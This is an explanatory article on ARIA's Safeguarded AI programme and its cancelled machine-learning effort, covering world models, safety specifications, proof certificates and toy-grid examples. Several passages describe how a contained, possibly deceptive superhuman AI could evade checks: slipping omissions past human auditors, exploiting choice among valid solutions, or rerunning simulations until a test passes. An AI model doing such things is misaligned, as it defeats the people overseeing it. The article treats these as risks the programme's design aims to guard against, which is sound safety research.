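# The machine-learning plan of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its cancellation

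## What Safeguarded AI set out to build, and the part given to machine learning

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. It runs from 2024 to 2027. Its founders wanted to show that people could use very capable AI in areas such as power grids and supply chains with a mathematical guarantee, meaning a proven upper limit on the probability that the system does harm. ARIA set aside £18 million for a machine-learning effort that would adapt the best existing AI models to this purpose, but cancelled it in late 2025, before awarding the money.

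ARIA was legally established on 25 January 2023. In the UK government's *Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established* (2023), the science minister George Freeman described it as an £800 million independent agency with unusual freedom to back the judgement of experts. Much of that freedom is given to its Programme Directors, who each choose a portfolio of projects. Safeguarded AI's Programme Director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", who published the programme's founding thesis in February 2024. That August, ARIA announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) that Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, would advise the whole programme, particularly on machine learning and applications. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, previously the programme's Technical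 Specialist, took over from Dalrymple in 2026, and he became Technical Advisor.

Dalrymple's starting point was a complaint about how developers test AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, took two standard methods: evaluations, in which a tester scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. A failure in either is good evidence of a problem. A clean result is weak evidence of safety, because users will try prompts that no tester tried and will wrap the model in software that no tester ran. He wanted a statement about every situation in a defined range:

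For every starting condition C in the family I, P(unsafe outcome | AI system, C) ≤ p.

The family I may contain infinitely many conditions, so running tests one at a time cannot establish the statement. Somebody has to prove it.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Bengio co-wrote, defines the three components such a guarantee needs.

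A world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, including the effects of anything the AI system might do. For a power grid, it would cover generators, lines, demand and how they can fail. Without a world model, a proof can only cover how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause in the world, which is where harm occurs.

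A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they may be. Dalrymple gave an example in his thesis:

P(someone suffers harm under the AI controller, and would not have suffered it had the controller done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Somebody has to choose the number on the right, and Dalrymple and colleagues thought that collective deliberation should ideally settle it.

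The verifier is the procedure that shows the AI system meets the specification, given the world model. The strongest verifiers produce a formal proof. Weaker ones produce a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing power grows.

Everything the verifier establishes is relative to the model, and the programme's designers knew that no single model would be right. ARIA's April 2024 call for theoretical work, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), therefore asked for descriptions that define a whole class of probabilistic models, with the safety bound holding for every member. This helps only if the truth lies inside the class. Dalrymple and colleagues offered a simple way to account for the remaining error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it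 in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand and n at a thousand, that probability is about 90%, far short of the 10⁻⁴ standard above. Even with a sound proof, most of the assurance therefore depends on the quality of the model.

### The gatekeeper workflow

ARIA used "gatekeeper" a little loosely, often to mean a single AI system that reduces the risks of other AI systems. In Dalrymple's detailed design, the gatekeeper is a workflow involving several AI models, human reviewers and a checking program.

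One of the demonstrations he had in mind was a controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers would start with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which its developer had already trained on a very large body of data. They would make several copies and fine-tune each, training it a little further for a single job. One copy would discuss risks and benefits with the groups that have a stake in the grid, and draft clauses of the specification from what they agreed. Another would question grid engineers. Others would read scientific papers or work through measurements, and propose pieces of the world model.

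Each proposal is a patch, a small change like those programmers submit to a shared code base. Human reviewers audit every patch, and a version-control system keeps the history. The result is a full specification and the range of conditions over which it has to hold.

Meanwhile, another copy of the frontier model becomes the controller. A training loop similar to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) adjusts it, and may also shrink or simplify the network, until it balances the grid well and is feasible to verify. A further copy searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification under every condition in the range, and records the proof as a certificate. The checker, a program that people have formally proved correct, then examines the certificate. If the certificate is invalid, the software returns an error message or a counterexample, and the search or the training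 resumes. If it is valid, the operators deploy the controller. Monitoring software then compares incoming data with the world model, because a mismatch may mean the proof no longer applies.

### Human-level assistants and a contained stronger model

Dalrymple planned to use AI of different capability levels for different tasks. In his diagram of the workflow, "roughly human-level" models help people write the specification and the world model, while "potentially strongly superhuman" models produce the proof and the controller. ARIA's April 2025 call for machine-learning proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), kept this division. The assistants are at or below human level, while the stronger system, which would be unsafe to deploy directly, works inside a secure box and supplies solutions to specific tasks along with their certificates. ARIA's follow-up call in June, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), compared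 the arrangement to "a secure production facility" that keeps frontier AI inside and releases narrower AI applications with guarantees.

The checker makes this tolerable, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can confirm the two prime factors of an enormous number by multiplying them together, without trusting whoever found them. Dalrymple wanted certificates to work the same way. An AI system that nobody understands or trusts would do the search, and a program simple enough for people to verify by hand would check the result. If the system is incompetent or deceptive, the worst it can do to the proof is fail to produce a valid one. ARIA also wanted certificates that a solution is unique, presumably because a system free to choose among many valid solutions could use that choice for its own purposes.

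No comparable program exists for checking the world model. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of equations, but not that the equations describe the actual grid. People who know the grid have to judge that, so Dalrymple treated their audit as the "root of trust" for the whole certification. A much more capable author of the model could slip an omission past them, and the resulting certificate would be valid but worthless. This is presumably why he capped the assistants at a level that human reviewers could hope to keep up with.

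The argument is strongest when the certificate is a proof. Dalrymple was unsure whether proofs would be feasible, so his revised *Safeguarded AI* of August 2024 also allowed a looser kind of certificate, the record of a randomised calculation whose answer becomes correct in the long run. Checking the record shows that the system actually carried out the calculation, but leaves open whether it ran for long enough, so trust in the answer depends on the method as well as the checker.

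### Three technical areas, and the claim about competitiveness

ARIA split the programme into three technical areas. The first, Scaffolding, was to build the modelling language, the proof checker and the interfaces for human experts. The second, Machine Learning, was to produce the fine-tuned models and the training methods. The third, Applications, was to turn the results into products for particular industries. In May 2026, Ammann renamed the first area Tooling in *Safeguarded AI* and, with machine learning gone, gave the label "TA2" to Applications. In documents from 2024 and 2025, "TA2" means machine learning.

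Dalrymple paired each area with a sceptical claim that it should refute. For Scaffolding, the claim was that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. For Applications, it was that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if provably safe systems existed. For machine learning, it was that even with a good specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive.

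This mattered because Dalrymple hoped that companies and states would eventually agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would have little reason to agree if it meant giving up nearly all of AI's value. His thesis contained a small game-theoretic model based on the years of research needed before it would be safe to release the full potential of superhuman agents, and the share of unconstrained AI's value that players could enjoy in the meantime. He put the current perception of these at about 30 years and 3%, which makes the game a deadlock, in which players do not want cooperation at all. After a successful programme, he expected the perception to move to about 13 years and 6%. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which cooperating is a rational choice for each player as long as the others cooperate too. These numbers are his assumptions and nobody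 has measured them, but they explain why he needed safe systems to provide only a modest share of unconstrained AI's value soon enough, rather than match it across the whole economy.

The machine-learning area had a more concrete test. The team was to train a controller for a complex and important system in simulation, with a verifiable bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour. The controller had to perform better than uncertified alternatives and cope better with adverse events. In April 2025 ARIA gave "LLM agent loops", in which a language model acts, observes the result and acts again, as an example of such an alternative. Teams in the applications area would supply the benchmarks.

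Passing this test would have been impressive, but it would have refuted only part of the claim. A better controller would show that a guarantee need not reduce performance, but not how much work the guarantee takes to produce, and the hours that experts spend building and auditing a world model could easily be the larger burden. Because the comparison would run in simulation, it also could not reveal errors in any assumptions the simulator shared with the world model. ARIA left that check to the applications area. The area's August 2024 call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), set a stretch goal of having a real operator use a safeguarded system in daily work by 2028.

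Dalrymple first divided the machine-learning work into four subareas, one of which concerned how stakeholders should decide on acceptable risks. The August 2024 revision moved that subject to Scaffolding and added one on reasoning with probabilities. This left four technical objectives:

- World-modelling: help experts turn what they know into a formal model and specification that people can audit.
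- Coherent reasoning: draw reliable conclusions from the model when exact calculation would take too long.
- Safety verification: establish whether a proposed action or plan keeps the risk of a violation below the threshold.
- Policy training: train controllers that perform well and can pass verification, with a safer backup for when verification fails.

ARIA planned to give all four objectives to a single new or existing non-profit, and told applicants not to tackle them separately or in sequence. The last three depend on the world model, but ARIA also expected that some approaches would need the second objective's reasoning tools just to make sure that the model did not contradict itself.

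## Drafting world models and safety specifications with AI

Engineers already formally verify some software and control systems, but those systems are simpler than a national grid, and modelling them takes a lot of work. Nora Ammann conceded both points in her defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The world-modelling objective depended on AI being able to do most of this work, leaving people to check the results.

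### From documents to a proposed change

Knowledge about a power grid is spread across many files and people. ARIA expected its fine-tuned assistants to work from spreadsheets, engineering drawings, images of charts, scientific papers, sensor records and conversations with engineers. For instance, an assistant might read the capacity of a line off a drawing and propose a small probabilistic model that includes that number. If two records contradicted each other, it would suggest a correction that made the data consistent and plausible. As measurements arrived, it would help with Bayesian updating, which shifts probability towards the parameter values that make those measurements likely. ARIA also wanted assistants that could conjecture models from data alone. The August 2024 revision of the thesis called for a distribution over such models, so that rival explanations of the same data would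 remain under consideration.

Each job ends in a patch, which engineers and assistants discuss in threads before the human audit, much as programmers review each other's code. In its April 2025 call, ARIA also required the world model to agree with current science and to predict the effects of any relevant intervention. Predicting these effects is harder than fitting past data. For example, the programme needed predictions of how a power grid would behave under a controller that nobody had yet built, but a log of grid frequency only records how the grid behaved under its old operators.

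The assistants would have written in a new modelling language, which theorists in the Scaffolding area were still designing. This was a good reason to fine-tune them, because the language, unlike Python, would not have appeared in a model's pre-training data. The timetable was awkward, though, because under ARIA's schedule the theorists were due to deliver the full description of the language in September 2026, nine months into the machine-learning team's two years.

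### A toy grid

A tiny example shows which parts of this work an AI could do. Let x be the deviation of a grid's frequency from its target, scaled so that 1 is the largest deviation the operator will accept in either direction. At each time step,

x(next) = x + u + w.

Here u is the controller's correction and w is a random disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The disturbance follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so about 95% of disturbances lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The safety specification is

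P(|x| reaches 1 within 10 steps) ≤ 1%.

An assistant could estimate the variance of the disturbances from a log. If x was 0.20, the correction was −0.15 and the next reading was 0.12, the disturbance must have been 0.07. Averaging the squares of the disturbances over every entry gives the variance. If nobody logged the corrections, the assistant cannot separate the disturbances from the operators' responses to them, and somebody has to notice that the corrections are missing.

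| Part of the example | What an AI could draft | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The equation | Its form, from textbooks and papers | Whether corrections take full effect within one step |
| Gaussian noise | The curve that best fits the log | Whether the log lacks rare, large disturbances |
| Variance of 0.01 | The estimate and its margin of error | Whether the grid will go on behaving as it did in the log |
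| Limit of 1 | The figure in the operator's rules | Whether damage starts there or earlier |
| 10 steps and 1% | The formula, from an engineer's sentence | Whether that much risk is acceptable |

The choice of 10 steps and 1% is easy to get wrong. If a step lasted one second, a day would contain 8,640 ten-step windows, and a controller that barely met the specification could reach the limit in about 86 of them. An assistant can show the operator this arithmetic, but the operator still has to decide whether 86 is too many.

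### A bound on harm to people

Frequency is at least something that an instrument can measure. Dalrymple's own example, a bound of 1 in 10,000, concerns harm to people. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) he wrote it as a formula, which with minor changes of layout is

E over ω ∼ Ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴.

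Its parts are as follows:

- ω is one complete way for everything uncertain to turn out, such as the weather, demand and equipment failures. Ω is the probability distribution from which ω comes.
- WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) is the course of events that the model predicts for that ω when the AI controller occupies the slot S. Putting DoNothing in the slot gives the course of events without any action by the AI.
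- Harmed(v) is true of a course of events if person v comes to harm in it.
- ∃v means that there is at least one such person, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- E is an average over all the ways things could turn out. The statement in brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, so its average is a probability.

The same ω appears on both sides of the comparison. If lightning would injure someone whatever the controller did, the injury therefore occurs in both courses of events and does not count against the AI.

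The formula still leaves a lot to human judgement. It counts harm to one person the same as harm to a thousand. It gives a controller no credit for the people it saves, and doesn't penalise it for failing to prevent an accident that would have happened anyway. "Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If it means that nobody balances the grid, the comparison case may be a blackout that hurts many people, and the AI could hurt those same people without breaking the specification. Comparing the AI with the grid's present control system would be much stricter. An assistant could write the formula correctly and still choose the wrong comparison. The August 2024 revision pointed to research on quantifying harm and on decision rules based on regret, which might give finer measures. But ARIA still used the do-nothing comparison as its example in 2026.

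### World-model levels W2 to W4

How much people can rely on a specification depends on the kind of world model it is based on. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. ARIA aimed this objective at levels 2 to 4.

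At W2, a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which describe what causes what and with what probability. People can test the system by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models that scientists have published, without auditing every model it generates. At W3, human experts fully audit the causal models, whether people or AI drafted them. At W4, the model has a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws, meaning that it may leave details open but never rules out anything those laws allow.

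The toy grid could reach W3 at best, since its variance comes from a log rather than physical law. One system can combine levels, with rigorous models of its machinery and looser models of the people around it. ARIA's demand for models that people can audit mostly corresponds to W3, so much depended on how well experts can find the faults in an AI's draft.

Dalrymple and colleagues thought language models could draft world models by writing probabilistic programs, which describe random processes in code. They expected predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty.

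### Experiments with AI-written models

Researchers have since tried this in several settings, usually with ordinary programming languages. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the approach is attractive because a world model written as code is separate from the language model that wrote it, so people can inspect, rerun and test it.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to write world models of ten board and card games. They invented four of the games so that no model could have seen them in training. They gave the language model each game's rules in plain English and records of a few games played with random moves, and it wrote a Python program covering the legal moves, the effect of each move, and the scoring. The researchers turned every recorded move into a test and returned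 the error messages to the model until the program passed every test or the budget ran out. A conventional search algorithm then used the program to plan moves. This combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, in nine of the ten games.

Other groups have gone beyond games. *Agent2World* (2025) had several AI agents write and test simulators for 18 environments in the style of MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. Planners scored 0.132 higher with these simulators than with those from the previous best method, on a scale that compares random behaviour with planning in the true environment. *RefineStat* (2025) is closer to what ARIA needed, because its models are probabilistic. A small language model writes a statistical model, and the software revises the statistical model's assumptions whenever standard reliability checks fail. The results were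 comparable to an earlier method's, which used two copies of the much larger GPT-4.

These experiments make the drafting part of ARIA's plan look realistic. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) makes the auditing part look harder, by showing how a draft can pass its tests and still be wrong. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak based on the players' remaining pieces to a small board game. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program that GPT-5.4 had written without the rule could pass every test if no random game in the test sample triggered the tiebreak. To measure precisely how much the missing rule hurt play, Aguilar Martín hand-built a model that played equivalently to the incomplete one. It was right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner visited. Over 4,800 games, the planner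 using it won 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules.

The expected damage follows a simple formula:

danger = (loss from lacking the rule) × (1 − r)ᴺ,

where r is the chance that a single random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. With r at 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time.

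More data did not fix the omission. The models reliably turned rules given in words into code, but they did not work out the missing rule from examples in any of the trials, even when Aguilar Martín chose examples from the relevant part of the game. Better-chosen tests did help to expose faults. In another game, a deliberately faulty model passed 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault. However, that planner knew the true rules, and nobody has an equivalent for a power grid. Records of past incidents are perhaps the nearest substitute.

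The same thing can happen on the toy grid. Suppose a large generator has a 1 in 500 chance of failing at each step, and a failure shifts x by 1.5. A log of 500 steps has a 37% chance of containing no failures. From such a log, the assistant would estimate the variance of the ordinary disturbances to within about 6% and reasonably report a good fit. If a controller cancels the whole deviation at every step, the chance of reaching the limit within ten steps is less than 1 in 10²¹ under the model. The true chance is about 2%, twice what the specification allows.

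An AI assistant might do better on a real grid than on an invented game, because its training data will include generator failures but cannot include Aguilar Martín's tiebreak. I expect this background knowledge to help most with hazards common to all grids. It helps much less with the quirks of a particular substation that only two engineers know about, which is why ARIA's plan to have assistants question experts was as important as the data extraction.

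### Experiments with AI-written specifications

Specifications raise a similar problem, and there may be no log to compare them with. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems and tested how well language models translated them into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. The models were good at identifying the basic facts in a sentence but worse at combining them into the right formula. In one case, GPT-4o missed that the system may take time to produce its output. On the toy grid, a comparable mistake would be to limit the deviation only at step 10 when the engineer meant at every step up to 10. The controller could then reach the limit at step 4, recover, and still pass.

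GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But better translation doesn't show whether the original sentence expressed what its author wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) says that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, reviewed several experiments on this problem. In one, language models wrote postconditions (statements that must be true when a piece of code finishes) for large Java projects with known bugs. These caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that an established tool had missed.

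In another of Lahiri's cases, GPT-4 wrote a two-line specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". The specification required every element of the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require the answer to include all the common elements, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct answers and seeing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. This matters for ARIA's reliance on auditors, because experts who can overlook an omission in a two-line specification can certainly overlook one in a model of a grid.

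The same technique could help ARIA's auditors. Software could take a safe run of the grid, change it into one that an engineer would call dangerous, and check whether the specification rejects it. People also judge concrete cases better than formulas. Lahiri described TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method would carry over well to an engineer who knows the grid and does not read formal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes another aid for such readers, a program that draws a formula as a timeline.

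Experts were still supplying the underlying model in late 2026, at least in some applied work. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) had language models translate users' goals into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. An expert had to develop the description of the possible actions and their effects, but in the paper's setting, testing computer games, it needs changing only when the game changes substantially. A grid model would be reusable in the same way, which would spread the work of auditing it over many controllers.

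### Whether an auditable model can be good enough

Critics of the approach doubt that careful drafting and auditing can produce a model worth relying on. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example was the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about the onboard software but none about the physical landing. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the approach only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

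ARIA's main reply was to choose its applications carefully. It looked for domains that are "known in principle", with a solid scientific consensus and measurements that are not too hard to take, and "predictable in principle", so that small differences at the start do not lead to very different outcomes. The difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Electricity grids fit this description fairly well, and a grid controller can read the frequency from an instrument. Self-driving cars fit it less well, because they rely on machine learning to turn camera images into a picture of the road. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a picture.

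The programme's other reply was to use whole classes of models to represent ignorance as well as chance. Where engineers cannot justify probabilities for a disturbance, they can specify a range instead, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst case in that range. Ammann stressed that such a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. "The temperature stays below 50" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature. The model also does not need complete data about the starting conditions, which answers part of Dickson's objection.

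Suppose the toy grid's engineers add an unexplained disturbance d to the equation, knowing only that it lies between −D and D. With d at its worst value throughout, the controller that cancels every deviation has about 3 chances in a million of reaching the limit within ten steps if D is 0.5. If D is 0.7, the chance is 1.3% and the specification fails. If D is 1, the controller is almost certain to reach the limit. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the true value, but a range wide enough to be safe may make it impossible to guarantee anything. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* made this complaint, and thought it absurd to claim that sound models of this kind could be tight enough to be useful.

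For machinery, I think the commenter is too pessimistic. Engineers often do know limits on how much a component can change in a second, and a failed guarantee may still show that the grid needs more reserve power rather than a better controller. The complaint is much stronger where harm depends on human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them. This works for electricity demand, which has a physical maximum. Another commenter in the same Alignment Forum discussion asked how anyone would do this for human psychology, to guarantee that an AI does not exploit it. If the set were broad enough to include everyone a clever system might manipulate, the guarantee would probably rule out almost any useful conversation.

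Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That seems right, but people may not be able to read a model inside a powerful AI. They accepted that a model of human behaviour might have to give up either accuracy or interpretability. Their case for W3 is therefore strongest in the kind of domain ARIA chose, and it does not extend easily to a general-purpose assistant.

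Even for a grid, facts that are "known in principle" are known to somebody but may be missing from the model. Building the model therefore has to include asking directly what could go wrong, as Hatfield-Dodds recommended. ARIA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. When it moved the authoring work to the tooling area in 2026, it asked for auditing tools that alert people to edge cases and hidden assumptions.

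For errors that survive the audit, Ammann relied on monitoring, with a more conservative controller ready to take over. The commenter on LessWrong thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who had a guarantee. That is a little unfair, since the guarantee was conditional on the model being right, and monitoring checks whether it is. How much monitoring helps depends on how quickly the error does damage. If the disturbances on the toy grid slowly grow larger than those in the log, the monitor has time to detect the change. If a generator fails and shifts x by 1.5 in a single step, the frequency is already past the limit when the first unusual reading arrives.

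## Reasoning from the model and certifying a safety bound

An audited world model describes how a grid behaves. An operator wants to know something more specific, such as how likely a particular controller is to let the frequency reach its limit. Two of ARIA's four objectives, coherent reasoning and safety verification, covered deriving such estimates from the model.

### Why exact reasoning is often impractical

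On the toy grid, the reasoning can be done exactly with a calculator. Suppose the engineers think the disturbances have a variance of 0.01 with 99% probability and 0.04 with 1% probability. They log ten disturbances whose squares average 0.03. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the odds on the larger variance by how many times more probable the log is under that variance than under the smaller one. That factor is about 75, so the probability of the larger variance rises from 1% to 43%.

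This was easy because there were only two possibilities. A real grid has many parts that may have failed, and n such parts have 2ⁿ combinations. With 100 parts that is about 10³⁰, and a computer that examined a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years. If the parts were independent, the calculation would break up into small pieces, but they aren't, because when one line fails its current moves to the neighbouring lines. Good algorithms exploit whatever structure remains, but in the worst case the time exact methods need still grows exponentially with the number of parts.

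Asking a language model for the probabilities is much quicker, but its answers may be inconsistent. Suppose it puts the chance of an overload tomorrow at 2%. Asked separately, it gives a 10% chance of an overload if there is a storm, 1% if there is no storm, and a 30% chance of a storm. Those three numbers imply a 3.7% chance of an overload, but anyone who had to meet a 3% limit could quote the 2% instead. ARIA wanted "reliable coherence", which it did not expect from a network trained end to end without explicit constraints.

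### Amortised inference and guided solvers

ARIA proposed two kinds of shortcut. One is amortised inference, in which engineers train a neural network to give quick approximate answers to probability questions. Software first runs the world model many thousands of times, choosing the hidden facts at random and recording what the instruments would show. The network then learns to infer the hidden facts from the readings. Training is slow, but the trained network can be reused for every later question, each of which takes a single pass through it.

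For the toy grid, 99 out of 100 simulated logs would come from the smaller variance. Among the few logs that look like the engineers' own, 43% would come from the larger variance, and a well-trained network would output that figure without applying Bayes' rule.

The hidden fact can also be an entire theory of how the system works. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested using generative flow networks, which learn to propose each theory with roughly its probability given the data. They expected the proposals to approach the correct probabilities as the network grew or trained for longer. Sequential Monte Carlo, an older method that maintains many guesses and reweights them as data arrives, also approaches the correct probabilities as the number of guesses increases. The network can suggest guesses for sequential Monte Carlo and then train on the results.

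An amortised answer can be wrong without looking wrong. Errors are most likely for rare events, which are the main concern of a safety analysis, because the simulated runs contain few of them. Engineers can simulate rare failures more often and correct for this afterwards, but only if they know which failures to look for.

The other shortcut uses a neural network to guide an exact solver. Suppose the question is whether any three failures together could overload a certain line. The solver assumes one failure, works out the consequences, assumes another, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. The order in which it tries failures can determine whether it takes seconds or years, so the network suggests an order. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the answer wrong, because the solver still works out every consequence itself. Guided solvers are therefore the safer choice when they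 can finish.

### The August 2024 revision

ARIA's first plan had a subarea called "Proof-search ML", in which fine-tuned frontier models would search for proof certificates. ARIA wanted the certificates to put an upper bound on the probability that a learned controller violates its specification. Such a bound is sound, meaning the true probability cannot exceed it if the world model is right.

ARIA relaxed this in the August 2024 revision of the thesis, which is labelled version 1.2 in its file name but v1.1 on its title page. It added coherent reasoning as an objective and accepted estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that they included adversarial training, which steers the system towards the cases most likely to prove it wrong. ARIA also changed the first version's statement that the satisfaction of specifications "can be quantitatively verified"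 to say that it "can be quantified with at least asymptotic correctness".

ARIA said it needed the new objective to cover all the approaches it wanted to explore. The revision appeared the month Bengio was appointed. He had worked on generative flow networks, so he may well have influenced the change.

The stakeholder work that the revision moved to Scaffolding included deciding whether each deployment, release or publication should go ahead. ARIA now wanted two to four teams of social scientists to develop the process for these decisions in the open, while the machine-learning work stayed in a secure environment. This seems a clear improvement, because the builders of a powerful system should not also run the process that decides whether it is safe enough to use. It is less clear whether ARIA was right to relax the standard of proof, because that depends on how much the weaker kinds of evidence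 are worth.

### Verification levels V6 to V9

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked verifiers from V0, which give no quantitative guarantee, to V10, which give a proof short enough for people to read and check. ARIA placed coherent reasoning at V6 and safety verification at V7 to V9.

| Level | What the verifier provides | What it lacks compared with the next level up |
|---|---|---|
| V9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | A proof that people can read |
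| V8 | An estimate, with a formula for the error that remains after a given amount of computation | Certainty that the true probability is below the stated figure |
| V7 | An estimate that is correct in the limit, from a search that starts where failures seem most likely | Any measure of the remaining error |
| V6 | An estimate that is correct in the limit | A search aimed at the dangerous cases |

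Dalrymple and colleagues noted that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that only a computer can read, so such a proof may be good enough. The drop from V9 to V8 matters more. An example of V8 is to simulate the toy grid 299 times for ten steps each. If no run reaches the limit, the engineers can be 95% confident that the risk in the model is below 1%. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 such runs. But a controller with a risk of exactly 1% would pass the first test about one time in twenty, and a deceptive AI could repeat the simulation until it passed. This is presumably why ARIA wanted the random numbers to come from a verifiable public source.

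At V7 the engineers know that more computation will help, but not whether they need another hour or another century.

V7 and V6 differ when the model contains a range instead of a probability. Suppose the controller removes half the deviation at each step, and an unexplained disturbance on the grid can take any value from −0.35 to 0.35. If software draws the disturbance at random at every step, the risk of reaching the limit within ten steps is below 1 in 10,000. If the disturbance stays at 0.35 throughout, the risk is above 2%. Random sampling would eventually find this case, but only about one run in ten billion draws all ten values from the top tenth of the range. A search that keeps adjusting the disturbance in whichever direction raises the risk would find it almost immediately.

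Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees need V8, V9 or V10, yet ARIA's revised objective accepted V7. A team could therefore have met the objective without producing what the programme's own position paper considered a strong guarantee. V7 would still be useful for finding faults and would be a sensible step towards something better. But after any finite amount of computation, ARIA's original complaint about testing also applies to a V7 verifier, because a clean result is little evidence about the cases nobody tried.

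### A certificate for the toy grid

A V9 bound can be surprisingly short. Let the controller on the toy grid remove half the deviation, so that u = −0.5x and

x(next) = 0.5x + w.

The specification is again that |x| should have at most a 1% chance of reaching 1 within ten steps, starting from x = 0.

To prove this, one looks for a function B that gives every state a danger score. It must never be negative, must be at least 1 on every unsafe state, and must rise on average by at most c per step from any safe state. Then

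P(reaching an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ B(start) + cT.

This is because, if each run is stopped as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average score over all runs after T steps is at most B(start) + cT. Each run that became unsafe has a score of at least 1, and no run has a negative score, so the fraction of unsafe runs cannot exceed the average score.

The simplest candidate is B = x². The average of (0.5x + w)² is 0.25x² + 0.01, so the score rises on average by 0.01 − 0.75x². This is never more than 0.01, and since B is 0 at the start, the bound over ten steps is 10%, which is not good enough.

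With B = x⁴, the average rise is

0.0003 + 0.015x² − 0.9375x⁴.

Its maximum is 0.00036, at x² = 0.008. This gives a bound of 0.36%, and the controller passes. The fourth power works better because it is tiny near zero, where the frequency nearly always is, and grows steeply near the limit.

Finding the right function and the number 0.00036 took some work, but checking them does not. The certificate can include the identity

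0.00036 − (average rise) = 0.9375(x² − 0.008)².

A square is never negative, so the rise never exceeds 0.00036. A short program can confirm the identity by multiplying out the bracket, regardless of how it was found. If the search had proposed c = 0.0003, which holds at x = 0, a verifier could have returned the counterexample x = 0.1, where the score rises by about 0.00036.

All this assumes that the variance is 0.01. If it is really 0.04, the same fourth-power function gives a bound of about 5.8%, and the proof of the 1% limit is gone. The grid itself may be fine, though, as a comparison of four functions shows:

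| Function B | Ten-step bound, variance 0.01 | Ten-step bound, variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 10% | 40% |
| x⁴ | 0.36% | 5.8% |
| (e^(8x²) − 1) / (e⁸ − 1) | 0.03% | 0.24% |
| (e^(32x²) − 1) / (e³² − 1) | about 1 in 10¹³ | none |
| True probability | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ | about 0.012% |

Even with the larger variance, the controller comfortably meets the specification, as the function in the third row proves. Failure to find a certificate may therefore mean only that the search method was too weak, which is one reason to give the job to a very capable AI.

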